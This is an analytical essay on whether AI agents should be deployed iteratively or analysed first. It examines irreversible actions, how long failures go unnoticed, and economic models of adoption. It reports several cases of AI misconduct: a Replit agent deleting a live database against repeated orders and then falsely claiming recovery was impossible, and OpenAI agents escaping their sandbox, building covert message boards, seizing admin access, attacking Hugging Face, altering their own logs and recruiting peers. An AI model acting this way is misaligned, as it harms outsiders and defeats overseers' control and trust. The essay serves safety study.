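In the largest published measurement, a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the calls, and 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way.

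These figures are reassuring about ordinary use at the time, but they have serious limits. They cover only one provider, and some of the calls may have been tests with no real effects. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the calls instead of reading them themselves, and they checked its judgements against internal data where they could. Those checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Claude also had to judge each call in isolation, so it could have classed the deletion of a company's last backup as routine tidying.

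The sample also predates the agents that now cause the most concern. In January 2026, only about one in 1,000 of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes. OpenAI's long-running model later spent an hour just getting out of its sandbox. Humans were already involved in a smaller share of calls for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%).

An agent also makes many calls that only look something up, which lowers the irreversible share. In Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue, 62% of the tools change nothing, but they rated 57% of the other 203 as irreversible. Their ratings are drafts, and the catalogue counts available tools rather than how often agents use them. Still, the irreversible share of calls that change something could be many times higher than 0.8%.

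The share per call is misleading for another reason, which is that users give agents tasks, not calls. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task of *k* calls would include at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.008)^*k*

That gives about 33% for a task of 50 calls and 80% for a task of 200.

Calls aren't independent, though, because what an agent does next depends on its task and on what it has already done. An agent that answers customers may end every task by sending an email, while one that only suggests repairs may never do anything irreversible. With the same 0.8% average, the share of 200-call tasks that include an irreversible call could be as low as 0.8%, if every call in those tasks is irreversible, or as high as 100%, if each task includes one or two. The shop would learn more from counting the irreversible calls in its own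 agent's logs than from any average across thousands of companies.

Most irreversible actions are what the user wanted. Anthropic's sample of a million calls contained about 8,000 irreversible actions, and if 1% of those were mistakes, that would be 80 permanent mistakes. They would probably occur in groups. For example, an agent that misunderstands which customers should get a refund notice may send the wrong notice to all of them.

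### The code submission that OpenAI closed

OpenAI's long-running model went against instructions and submitted its work to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had found a better way to reduce the size of the adjustments made during training. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but the contest's next six records all cite it. Together, those records lowered the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890.

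One of those records came from another developer's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was running on the contest. Opus saw the submission, used its discoveries and gave it credit. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the company's agents had access to the contest's current submissions and needed other people's advances to keep improving. They didn't reliably check for new submissions during a run, so ideas did not spread among them instantly.

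OpenAI could undo the submission only in the sense that it was no longer open. It couldn't remove the idea from six later results, and by then trying to would have been unfair to the other contestants. Nobody seems to have been harmed, and the contest gained a useful method. But a customer's medical records or a way to break into a bank could have spread the same way. As more agents read public sites for their work, a company that publishes something by mistake will have less time to remove it before someone uses it.

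### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. It still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote on July 19 that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), and Fortune (2025) also reported that he had recovered the data. Some descriptions of the case still get this wrong, including the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which refers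 to permanent data loss.

According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, although The Stack found that the company's public guide already described a rollback feature. Because Lemkin believed the agent, he nearly lost data that he could have recovered at any time. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

The first assessments of whether the data could be recovered were too pessimistic both here and at PocketOS. Excessive optimism would be worse, because an agent that wrongly believes it can restore a database has less reason to hesitate before deleting it. Whether an agent has to ask permission therefore shouldn't depend on its own judgment of whether the action is reversible.

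### Making actions easier to undo

Engineers can make many actions more reversible before an agent takes them. Replit's first remedy was to give each app separate databases for development and live use, and to keep the agent in the development one by default. This takes little effort and is very effective, but while the agent is kept out of the live database, it can't fix urgent faults there.

Snapshots, or saved copies of a system at a given moment, take up storage, and restoring one loses whatever happened after it was taken. Replit offers a full daily copy of the live database as a cheaper addition to more frequent restore points. If the shop had only the daily copy and restored it just before the next one was due, it would lose almost a full day of orders. Someone also has to know what the snapshot covers. A standard rollback on Replit removes every later change to the app but leaves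 the database as it is, and users have to restore a live database separately. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshots, or the shop could lose them when it needs them most.

In a dry run, the agent reports what an action would do without doing it. A notice that a command would delete 1,206 executives' records might have prevented the Replit deletion if the software had required a person to read it before the command ran. Dry runs take time and attention, and they work best inside systems that the shop controls. They can show which customers would get an email, but not what they would do after reading it.

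A delay gives people time to cancel a mistaken action. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began applying its 48-hour delay on deletions to requests from software, including agents. The provider has to store the data for two more days, and customers with a good reason to delete something quickly have to wait. For email, a long delay would remove much of the benefit of having an agent answer.

The shop could instead require a person's approval for a short list of actions. To estimate the burden, Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often different rules would have made it stop and ask for approval. They also counted how many harmful actions each rule would have caught in 29 runs where hostile instructions had misled the agent.

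| Rule | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Also ask before the agent contacts unapproved outside addresses after reading data | 1,904 | 29 |

The shortest list saves about 800 requests but misses 20 of the 29 harmful actions. The last rule catches 11 more harmful actions than the second, with only nine more requests, because it takes into account what the agent did earlier. A web request can leak private data that the agent has just read, because the address can contain that data. All 11 extra catches depend on treating web requests as possible leaks, so the result may not hold for other kinds of attack.

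At the last rule's rate, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would get about 1,575 approval requests. If reviewing each took 30 seconds, that would be about 13 hours of work every day, and a person who approves hundreds of harmless actions in a row may stop reading them. The replay couldn't show whether people would have refused the 29 harmful actions. Anthropic argues against laws that would require approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather have people able to watch and step in. Its most experienced users already work this way, interrupting Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But stepping in can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

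### How much of the objection this answers

Supporters of iterative deployment can use this kind of engineering to answer the objection for a large class of work. If the shop's coding agent works on a copy of the site, snapshots are stored where it can't access them, and a person approves each update before it is published, most of the agent's mistakes will waste only some time and storage. The shop can then learn from real use without first determining whether the agent has a hidden goal.

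Engineers can test many ways of undoing an agent's actions before the agent starts. For example, they can delete a copy of the database, restore it and time how long that takes. An agent may recognize a test and behave differently, but a backup won't. The test still has to use realistic conditions. Waghmare and Sufi found that a documented way to undo a change in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge.

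The objection still holds for actions whose effects leave the shop's control. Restoring a snapshot can't remove an email from a stranger's inbox, and a compensating payment can't make leaked medical records private again. Developers can reduce the number of such actions by withholding permissions or adding delays, but some of an agent's most valuable work involves dealing with outsiders. If the agent needs approval for every message to a customer, the shop loses much of the benefit it wanted from an agent that works overnight.

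Reversibility also depends on the agent not tampering with the means of recovery. Snapshots and delays protect well against an agent's mistakes, but much less well against an agent that looks for ways around its restrictions, as OpenAI's long-running model did. The choice between deploying first and analyzing first matters most for permission to change the backups or publish a model's weights, because a developer that waits can still grant it later, but may be unable to take it back after granting it too early.

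## How long failures go unnoticed

Many ways of undoing an agent's mistakes have a time limit. The shop can cancel an email only during its ten-minute hold, and Railway's customers have 48 hours to cancel a deletion. So whether the shop can safely learn from real use depends on how quickly somebody would stop a failure.

### Four intervals

Suppose the shop's coding agent publishes a repair at 1 a.m. on a Monday, and the new code charges some customers sales tax twice. The first complaint arrives at 9 a.m. An engineer doesn't open it until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and then assumes the customer misread the receipt. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, six more customers have complained. The engineer finds the faulty line, and an hour later the old code is back on the site.

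The failure lasted 81 hours. Eight passed before the first signal appeared, 24 more before someone noticed it, 48 more before anyone understood it, and one more before the failure was stopped. The detection lag is the first 80 hours, but the shop kept overcharging customers during the last hour, so the time it takes to stop a failure also matters.

Different measures shorten different parts of the delay. A program that compared each tax charge with the official rate could have raised an alert within minutes, and an employee on duty would have read the complaint sooner. A log linking each charge to the latest change in the code would have helped the engineer find the cause. A faster way to restore the old code would have saved less than an hour.

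### Rare failures

Customers complain about double charges, but many failures are rarer and harder to see. Suppose a company runs its agents 50,000 times a day, one run in 100,000 fails seriously, and people notice one failure in ten. There is a failure every two days on average. If *N* is the number of runs a day, *p* the failure rate and *d* the share of failures that people notice, then:

mean wait until the first noticed failure = 1 / (*N* × *p* × *d*) = 1 / (50,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1) = 20 days

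mean number of failures by then = 1 / *d* = 10

The ten failures include the one someone notices. These figures are averages. If the failures are independent, the company has about a 22% chance of waiting more than 30 days for someone to notice a failure, and a 5% chance of waiting more than 60.

The average number of failures before people notice one depends only on the share they notice. If the company cut its use to 500 runs a day, that average would still be ten, but it would take about 2,000 days to have that many failures. A three-month trial of that size would have only about a 4% chance of revealing the problem. Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly say that wide use uncovers rare failures sooner, but just as many happen on average before one is noticed. The company would therefore do better to find them while the agent's permissions are narrow and each failure does little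 harm.

### The Hugging Face incident by date

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company published enough dates to measure the intervals in a real case. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report released with it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, the first message on what became an unauthorised message board | OpenAI reports no sign that anyone saw it |
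| May 26 | Agents reached the internet when they weren't supposed to | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service the day before | A security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test, and they advised that it need not stop |
| July 4 | Heavy activity by the agents caused an outage | On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident and took the service offline |
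| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests the day before |
| July 9–13 | Agents broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's | OpenAI didn't know |
| July 16 | Agents were still active inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| July 19 | Agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert at 12:03 UTC led OpenAI to start stopping the tests at 17:37 |
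| July 20 | OpenAI was removing accounts the agents had created | OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face intrusion |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. Axios reported that they also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent that interferes with monitoring can make its later actions harder to detect, although OpenAI doesn't report that these agents did so.

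OpenAI had two failures to detect, the agents' unauthorised messages and their attacks on outsiders, and the lags look quite different.

| Failure | Failure to signal | Signal to notice | Notice to understanding | Understanding to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages, from May 12 | About 14 days | None, since staff saw the activity themselves | About 54 days, until July 19 | Hours |
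| Access to outside systems, from July 9 | 7 days, until Hugging Face's disclosure | 1 day | 3 days, until July 20 | None, since OpenAI had begun stopping the tests on July 19 |

The longest interval by far was between noticing the behaviour and understanding it, which took up 54 of the 68 days from the first message to July 19. Even after the June 27 alert, OpenAI took another 22 days to understand it. More sensitive monitoring would not have solved this problem, because people had already seen the behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

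The July 5 response shows the risk of fixing a failure before fully understanding it. OpenAI closed the flaw the agents had used, cancelled their credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. But the agents that drove the later attack had been trained while the old board existed, and they found another way to communicate. They were back on the internet about two days after the rebuilt service came online.

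Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says the company detected the attack earlier that week, after the attackers had spent a weekend moving through its systems. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own servers but didn't know whose they were. OpenAI, which could have stopped them, didn't know they were attacking anyone. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

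Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards against misuse can therefore delay the people responding to an attack, unless they have a suitable model ready.

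The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI recognised its agents' role in it. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, including those of all the main coordinators that investigators identified. OpenAI's decision to stop the tests prevented further harm but came too late to limit the attack.

### Differences between the accounts

The length of the outside intrusion depends on what counts as its start. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13. Counting from July 11 would shorten the lag before OpenAI's recognition from 11 days to nine. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August, dates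 the company's first contact with Hugging Face to July 16 instead of July 17. None of these differences changes which interval was longest.

The accounts also disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the answers to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI says the scorer it used never checked how an agent got its answer, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

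Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had unusual access for outsiders. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the model that drove the attack, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although other copies of it had taken part.

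Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded OpenAI's process for detecting and investigating the incident. The dates when OpenAI's staff noticed and understood the failure therefore come from OpenAI alone. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also leaves out the exact prompt it gave the agents.

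METR has asked for outside researchers to get broader access in future investigations, so that they can run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By searching the training data, researchers could find out how long a behaviour had existed before anyone saw it, which they can't learn from a record of the final attack.

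### Why each side claims the incident

People who want deeper analysis before deployment can point out that OpenAI misjudged its sandbox and took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. They can argue that if the company couldn't control agents in a test, it has little basis for giving more capable ones to the public. Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that the incident is stronger evidence of danger in testing than in release, because it involved agents in training and testing, where OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it gives customers.

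OpenAI has some evidence for this reply. After the incident, it built a test of how readily its models attack the systems around them, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in its products. A separate reviewing model, also used in its products, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

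These results came after OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so they are weaker evidence about a new kind of attack. If even a hundredfold reduction applied equally to all 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 12 would remain, and a single agent had started the board. OpenAI also received an alert in June but let the test continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

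The incident complicates both positions because the agents harmed an outsider during pre-deployment analysis. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities. Without such tests, developers may release agents whose abilities they don't know, but the tests may endanger people who never agreed to take part. Tests of agents with tools therefore need their own permission limits and monitoring, even if nobody plans to release the agents.

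Other tests have also harmed outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute's in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which the model had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some runs with internet access. It reported that these included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That failure had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because OpenAI's disclosure about its own agents had prompted a review.

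Agents that researchers traced to OpenAI also used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, as a message board. According to Willison, they began posting on May 24, and a human moderator noticed on June 2 and started deleting the posts as spam. The agents responded by making backup copies. The moderator had no reason to think that the spam came from an AI company's agents. Outside researchers uncovered the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and Reuters reported their findings on September 4, just over three months after the moderator first noticed the posts.

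The wiki's dates are less certain than those of the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents used the site for roughly two months and made more than 15,000 edits, while Willison's timeline covers less than six weeks. OpenAI says the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that OpenAI had known about it for weeks before Reuters published the story. OpenAI's July 19 investigation began with an automated alert, so TNW goes too far in claiming that automated detection has never found such a breakout at OpenAI or Anthropic.

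### Failures that take longer to detect

An agent may misbehave only under certain conditions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason. A reviewer who read a few ordinary runs could easily have missed the problem. If 3% of the agents had joined, a reviewer reading 20 random transcripts would have had about a 54% chance of seeing none from those agents.

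More runs don't always shorten the wait for such failures. If the shop's agent miscalculates tax only on the last day of each quarter, the shop may have to wait three months to see the fault, however many orders it gets in between. It could find the fault sooner by changing the date in a sandbox, but only if someone thought the date might matter.

Some failures accumulate so slowly that no single run looks wrong. Suppose the shop's email agent answers 50 customers a day, and the share who complain rises from 2% to 3%. The shop would get three complaints every two days, up from two. It would need about a month of data to have an 80% chance of detecting this change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. By then, about 14 more customers than usual would have complained.

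A slow change can go completely unnoticed if people track the wrong measure. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that, as the attack on Hugging Face grew, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

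The calculation with 50,000 runs a day treats failures as independent, so it doesn't hold when they spread. If one agent cheated on the first day and the number of new cheaters doubled daily, the company would reach ten failures on the fourth day and would probably notice something much sooner than after 20 days. But if it then took another ten days to understand the problem, there would be about a thousand times as many new cheaters each day. A delay between noticing and understanding does much more harm when failures spread, and this was OpenAI's longest interval.

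A failure can also go unnoticed for longer when it spreads between agents. An engineer who looks at one agent's transcript may see a small breach of the rules and correct it, without realising that hundreds of other agents are doing the same. After the agents rebuilt the board in July, more than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Other agents refused to take part, so a reviewer who read only their transcripts might have concluded that the models were behaving well. A monitor that follows one trajectory at a time could also miss a plan that is spread across many.

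Concealment is a particular problem for developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning. Suppose a model takes 100 forbidden shortcuts a day and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. If it later mentions only 40 but still takes 100, a developer who counts the mentions will think the problem has halved, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts has tripled from 20 to 60.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face concealed some of their actions but were often frank about their reasons. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained successful alterations. All the alterations they found were small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and did not alter their recorded reasoning. Wijk and colleagues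 couldn't rule out subtler changes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the graders and monitors use different records.

### When monitoring is fast enough

A developer can add the time after the first notice to the earlier calculation. If *T* is the number of days between noticing a failure and stopping it, and failures continue at the same rate, then:

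expected failures before the stop = 1 / *d* + *N* × *p* × *T*

In the example, a company that stops the agent one day after first noticing a failure can expect 10.5 failures. With a 54-day delay like OpenAI's, it can expect 37. If people noticed 50% of failures instead of 10%, that number would fall only to 29. Cutting the delay to five days instead would reduce it to 12.5. A company that is slow to investigate may therefore gain more from clear rules about who must respond than from a better monitor.

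A more sensitive monitor can even slow investigators down. Suppose the company's monitor catches 90% of serious failures and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. It will raise about 50 false alarms a day and one real alarm about every two days. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, checking them all will take about 25 staff hours a day, and more than 99% of the checks will find no serious failure. As with approval requests, staff may stop paying attention. The company can raise the threshold for an alert and miss more failures, or stop suspicious runs automatically and interrupt more useful work.

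OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors identify concerning activity and has a 30-minute limit for clearing severe alerts, so a response could take an hour. Hugging Face's reconstruction implies that the agents averaged about 160 actions an hour, so they could still do a good deal in that time. But they took about 11 and a half hours to get from first seeing private data on Hugging Face's servers to running commands there. A team that understood the first step and responded within an hour would probably have prevented most of the harm.

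An hour is too long for a failure to go unnoticed when a single action can cause the harm. The shop can judge whether its monitoring is fast enough by comparing how long it takes to notice a failure with how long the action can still be repaired.

| Failure | How long the shop can repair it | Likely time to stop it | Can the shop learn from real use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent charges sales tax twice | Weeks for most customers, through refunds | A day, with an automatic comparison of charges and tax rates | Yes |
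| The agent writes the wrong price in an email | Ten minutes, during the hold | Minutes by day, or until morning at night | Only while someone is watching |
| The agent sends the customer list to a stranger | No time, if there is no hold | Minutes at best | No, so a person should approve such messages first |
| The agent disables backups it has never been able to reach before | Perhaps no time | Unknown | No, so the shop should withhold the permission |

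The shop can estimate its detection lag before it relies on these times. For example, it could plant a wrong tax charge in a test order, a misleading price in a draft and a forbidden login in the logs, without telling the people on duty. It would then record when someone notices each one, understands it and stops the agent. It should run some of these drills at night and at weekends, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on a Saturday. The drills can show whether an employee who sees something strange knows whom to call, and whether that person has the authority to switch off the agent, but not how long the shop would take to recognise a failure nobody had imagined.

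## What early failures cost and what they teach

When a company tries an agent on real work, it accepts some losses in exchange for what it learns. The trial is worth running if:

*V* + *B* > *N* × *p* × *T* × *c*

Here *V* is the value of the lesson and *B* is the value of the work the agent does in the meantime. The right-hand side is the expected loss, calculated from the number of runs a day, the failure rate, the number of days before the company stops the agent, and the average cost of a failure. The lesson is valuable only if it could change a later decision, so *V* is zero if the company would release the agent regardless of the trial's results.

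### Two agents with the same failure rate

Suppose a company has a booking agent and a payments agent. Each does 10,000 runs a day and fails once in every 10,000 runs. If the company takes five days to notice, understand and stop a failure, each agent fails about five times before the company stops the problem.

Each of the booking agent's failures costs $200 to repair, so its trial, with five failures, costs about $1,000. If the company can halve the failure rate by studying them, it saves $100 a day and recovers the cost in ten days.

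Most of the payments agent's failures also cost $200, but one in a hundred sends $5 million to a thief. Over the trial's five failures, the expected loss from large ones is 5 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $250,000. Yet there is about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) that none of the five is large, in which case the payments agent's record looks just like the booking agent's.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its payments agent can make the $5 million mistake. Five days without a large loss would lower that estimate only to 49%. To lower it to 5%, the company would need about 294 days without one. An agent that can make the mistake has about a 95% chance of making it in that time.

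Even if a failure is rare, a company with a dangerous agent will probably suffer the loss before it learns the agent is dangerous, because by the rule of three, ruling out a rarer failure takes a proportionally longer trial. Companies therefore learn least from deployment about rare, severe failures, which are the ones they most need to know about.

The company can avoid much of this problem by limiting the loss. If its bank blocks any payment above $10,000, the expected loss from the large failures falls from $250,000 to $500. The company may also learn about the large failures from the small ones if they have the same cause. For example, an agent that misreads account numbers will misread them on small payments too. But if the large loss would come from a kind of fraud that targets only large payments, the company can't learn about it from the small failures.

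### The value of waiting

Economists have studied similar choices since at least 1974, when Arrow and Fisher considered development that permanently damages the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They found that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible action. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain the result with a two-period model in *Quasi-Option Value*.

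Suppose a company is considering giving an AI agent a permission that the company couldn't take back. The permission would earn $1 million in the first year. After that, there is a 60% chance that it earns another $3 million and a 40% chance that it costs $4 million.

- Granting it now is worth 1 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = $1.2 million.
- Waiting a year and learning nothing is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = $0.2 million.
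- Waiting a year and learning which outcome to expect is worth 0.6 × 3 = $1.8 million, because the company would then refuse the permission if it was going to be harmful.

A company that ignored the chance to learn would wrongly grant the permission now. The $1.6 million difference between waiting with and without the knowledge is called the quasi-option value. It equals the expected loss that the company avoids by keeping the power to refuse. But if the permission earned $2 million in the first year, granting it now would be worth $2.2 million and would be the better choice.

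The result depends on people learning whether or not they act. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and accept that the result doesn't hold if people can learn only by going ahead. For example, an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil there is, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty.

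Developers learn about agents from both research and deployment. Researchers can look for a hidden goal before releasing an agent, but they may need real use to discover how strangers will try to trick it. The case for delaying release is therefore strongest when someone is doing research that could change the decision.

In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) assume that the chance of learning rises with the amount of development, as it does when an oil company drills deeper. They find that when information can also arrive without development, it is often best to develop part of the resource and preserve the rest, which is close to the reasoning behind staged release.

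### Slow adoption of a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose industries can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one, so more industries should switch.

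In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to appear, and half of the industries using the technology couldn't abandon it. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated risk would fall from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

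In this model, people should adopt a better technology more slowly, because the faster growth it brings makes a disaster more damaging. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters less.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, as in Arrow and Fisher's, waiting is attractive because people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assume this mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn. For agents, the assumption is partly true. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any release, so the world learned about the danger without public use, but only because OpenAI was running the agents with tools.

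The assumption that people can't switch back holds for a model whose weights anyone can download, and may come to hold for an agent that a business has relied on for years, but a shop can still drop a hosted agent it started using last month. The figure of 40 to 60 years also depends on the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years to appear. If agents' dangers appear within months, adoption could safely be much faster.

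### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because it assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

Let *b* be the benefit of a year's full use, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight given to the second year. If people can reverse adoption, and full use in the first year is certain to reveal any harm, then full use is worth:

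(*b* − μ*d*) + δ(1 − μ)*b*

Suppose *b* is $1 million, *d* is $3 million, μ is 35% and δ is 0.9. People lose $50,000 on average in the first year, but the second year is worth $585,000 because they continue only if the technology turned out to be harmless. They should therefore adopt the technology even though they expect to lose money on it in the first year.

The following table applies Gans's formulas to the same figures. It also includes cases with a lower chance of harm and with what Gans calls lab learning, where people discover harm without using the technology. The lab is assumed to detect 80% of harmful technologies.

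| How people learn about harm | Can they reverse adoption? | Best first-year use if the chance of harm is 25% | Best first-year use if it is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| By use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By use | No | 78% | 46% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

Learning by use favours faster adoption most clearly when people can reverse the adoption. If they can't, the chance to learn makes an optimist more careful and a pessimist more willing to try. Laboratory learning never raises first-year use above what it would be with no learning, because people can get the knowledge without that use.

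These assumptions are reasonable for the booking agent, because the company can switch it off and a few days of use reveal its usual mistakes. They fail for the payments agent, because five days of full use have only a 5% chance of revealing the large loss. If full use in Gans's first year also had a 5% chance of revealing harm, a clean year would lower the estimated chance of harm only from 35% to about 34%. That is still above the one-third at which expected damage equals the benefits, so people should not adopt the technology, even if they could reverse the decision.

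In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, Gans (2024) prefers more small-scale experiments to either a pause or a reckless release, so that people discover harms while they can still limit the damage.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by use with learning by waiting. They assume that a company knows at least as much as its regulator and may ignore some of the harm to others. They propose a limit on how quickly the company may scale up, which the regulator changes as evidence arrives. The limit stops a company that ignores the harm from going faster, while letting one with private reasons for caution go more slowly. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much harm it ignores.

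The speed limit is also easier to keep than many promises to be careful, because under Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumptions the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. But their model measures the technology's scale with a single number, so a regulator of agents would have to decide how much a new permission adds to that number compared with a thousand new users.

### Losses that fall on others

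The company in the trial calculation pays for all its agents' failures, but real developers often don't. Suppose the payments agent's developer would bear only 10% of a $5 million loss, and its customers would bear the rest. The trial's total expected loss is $250,000, but the developer's share is only $25,000. If the lesson is worth $100,000 to the developer, it will run the trial.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a risky technology too quickly for this reason. One of their remedies is a tax equal to the expected damage the company would otherwise ignore, which for this trial would be $225,000. A regulator would need to estimate that damage before the trial, which is hard for the failures that deployment reveals least often. They also suggest temporarily banning the technology where it could do the most harm, which requires less precise information.

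A developer can also undervalue a trial because other companies may share the benefit of its findings. If ten companies could each avoid $100,000 of losses by learning from the payments agent's failures, the findings would be worth $1 million in total. The trial might then benefit society, but only if the developer published them. Even then, other people would benefit at the expense of the customer who lost the money.

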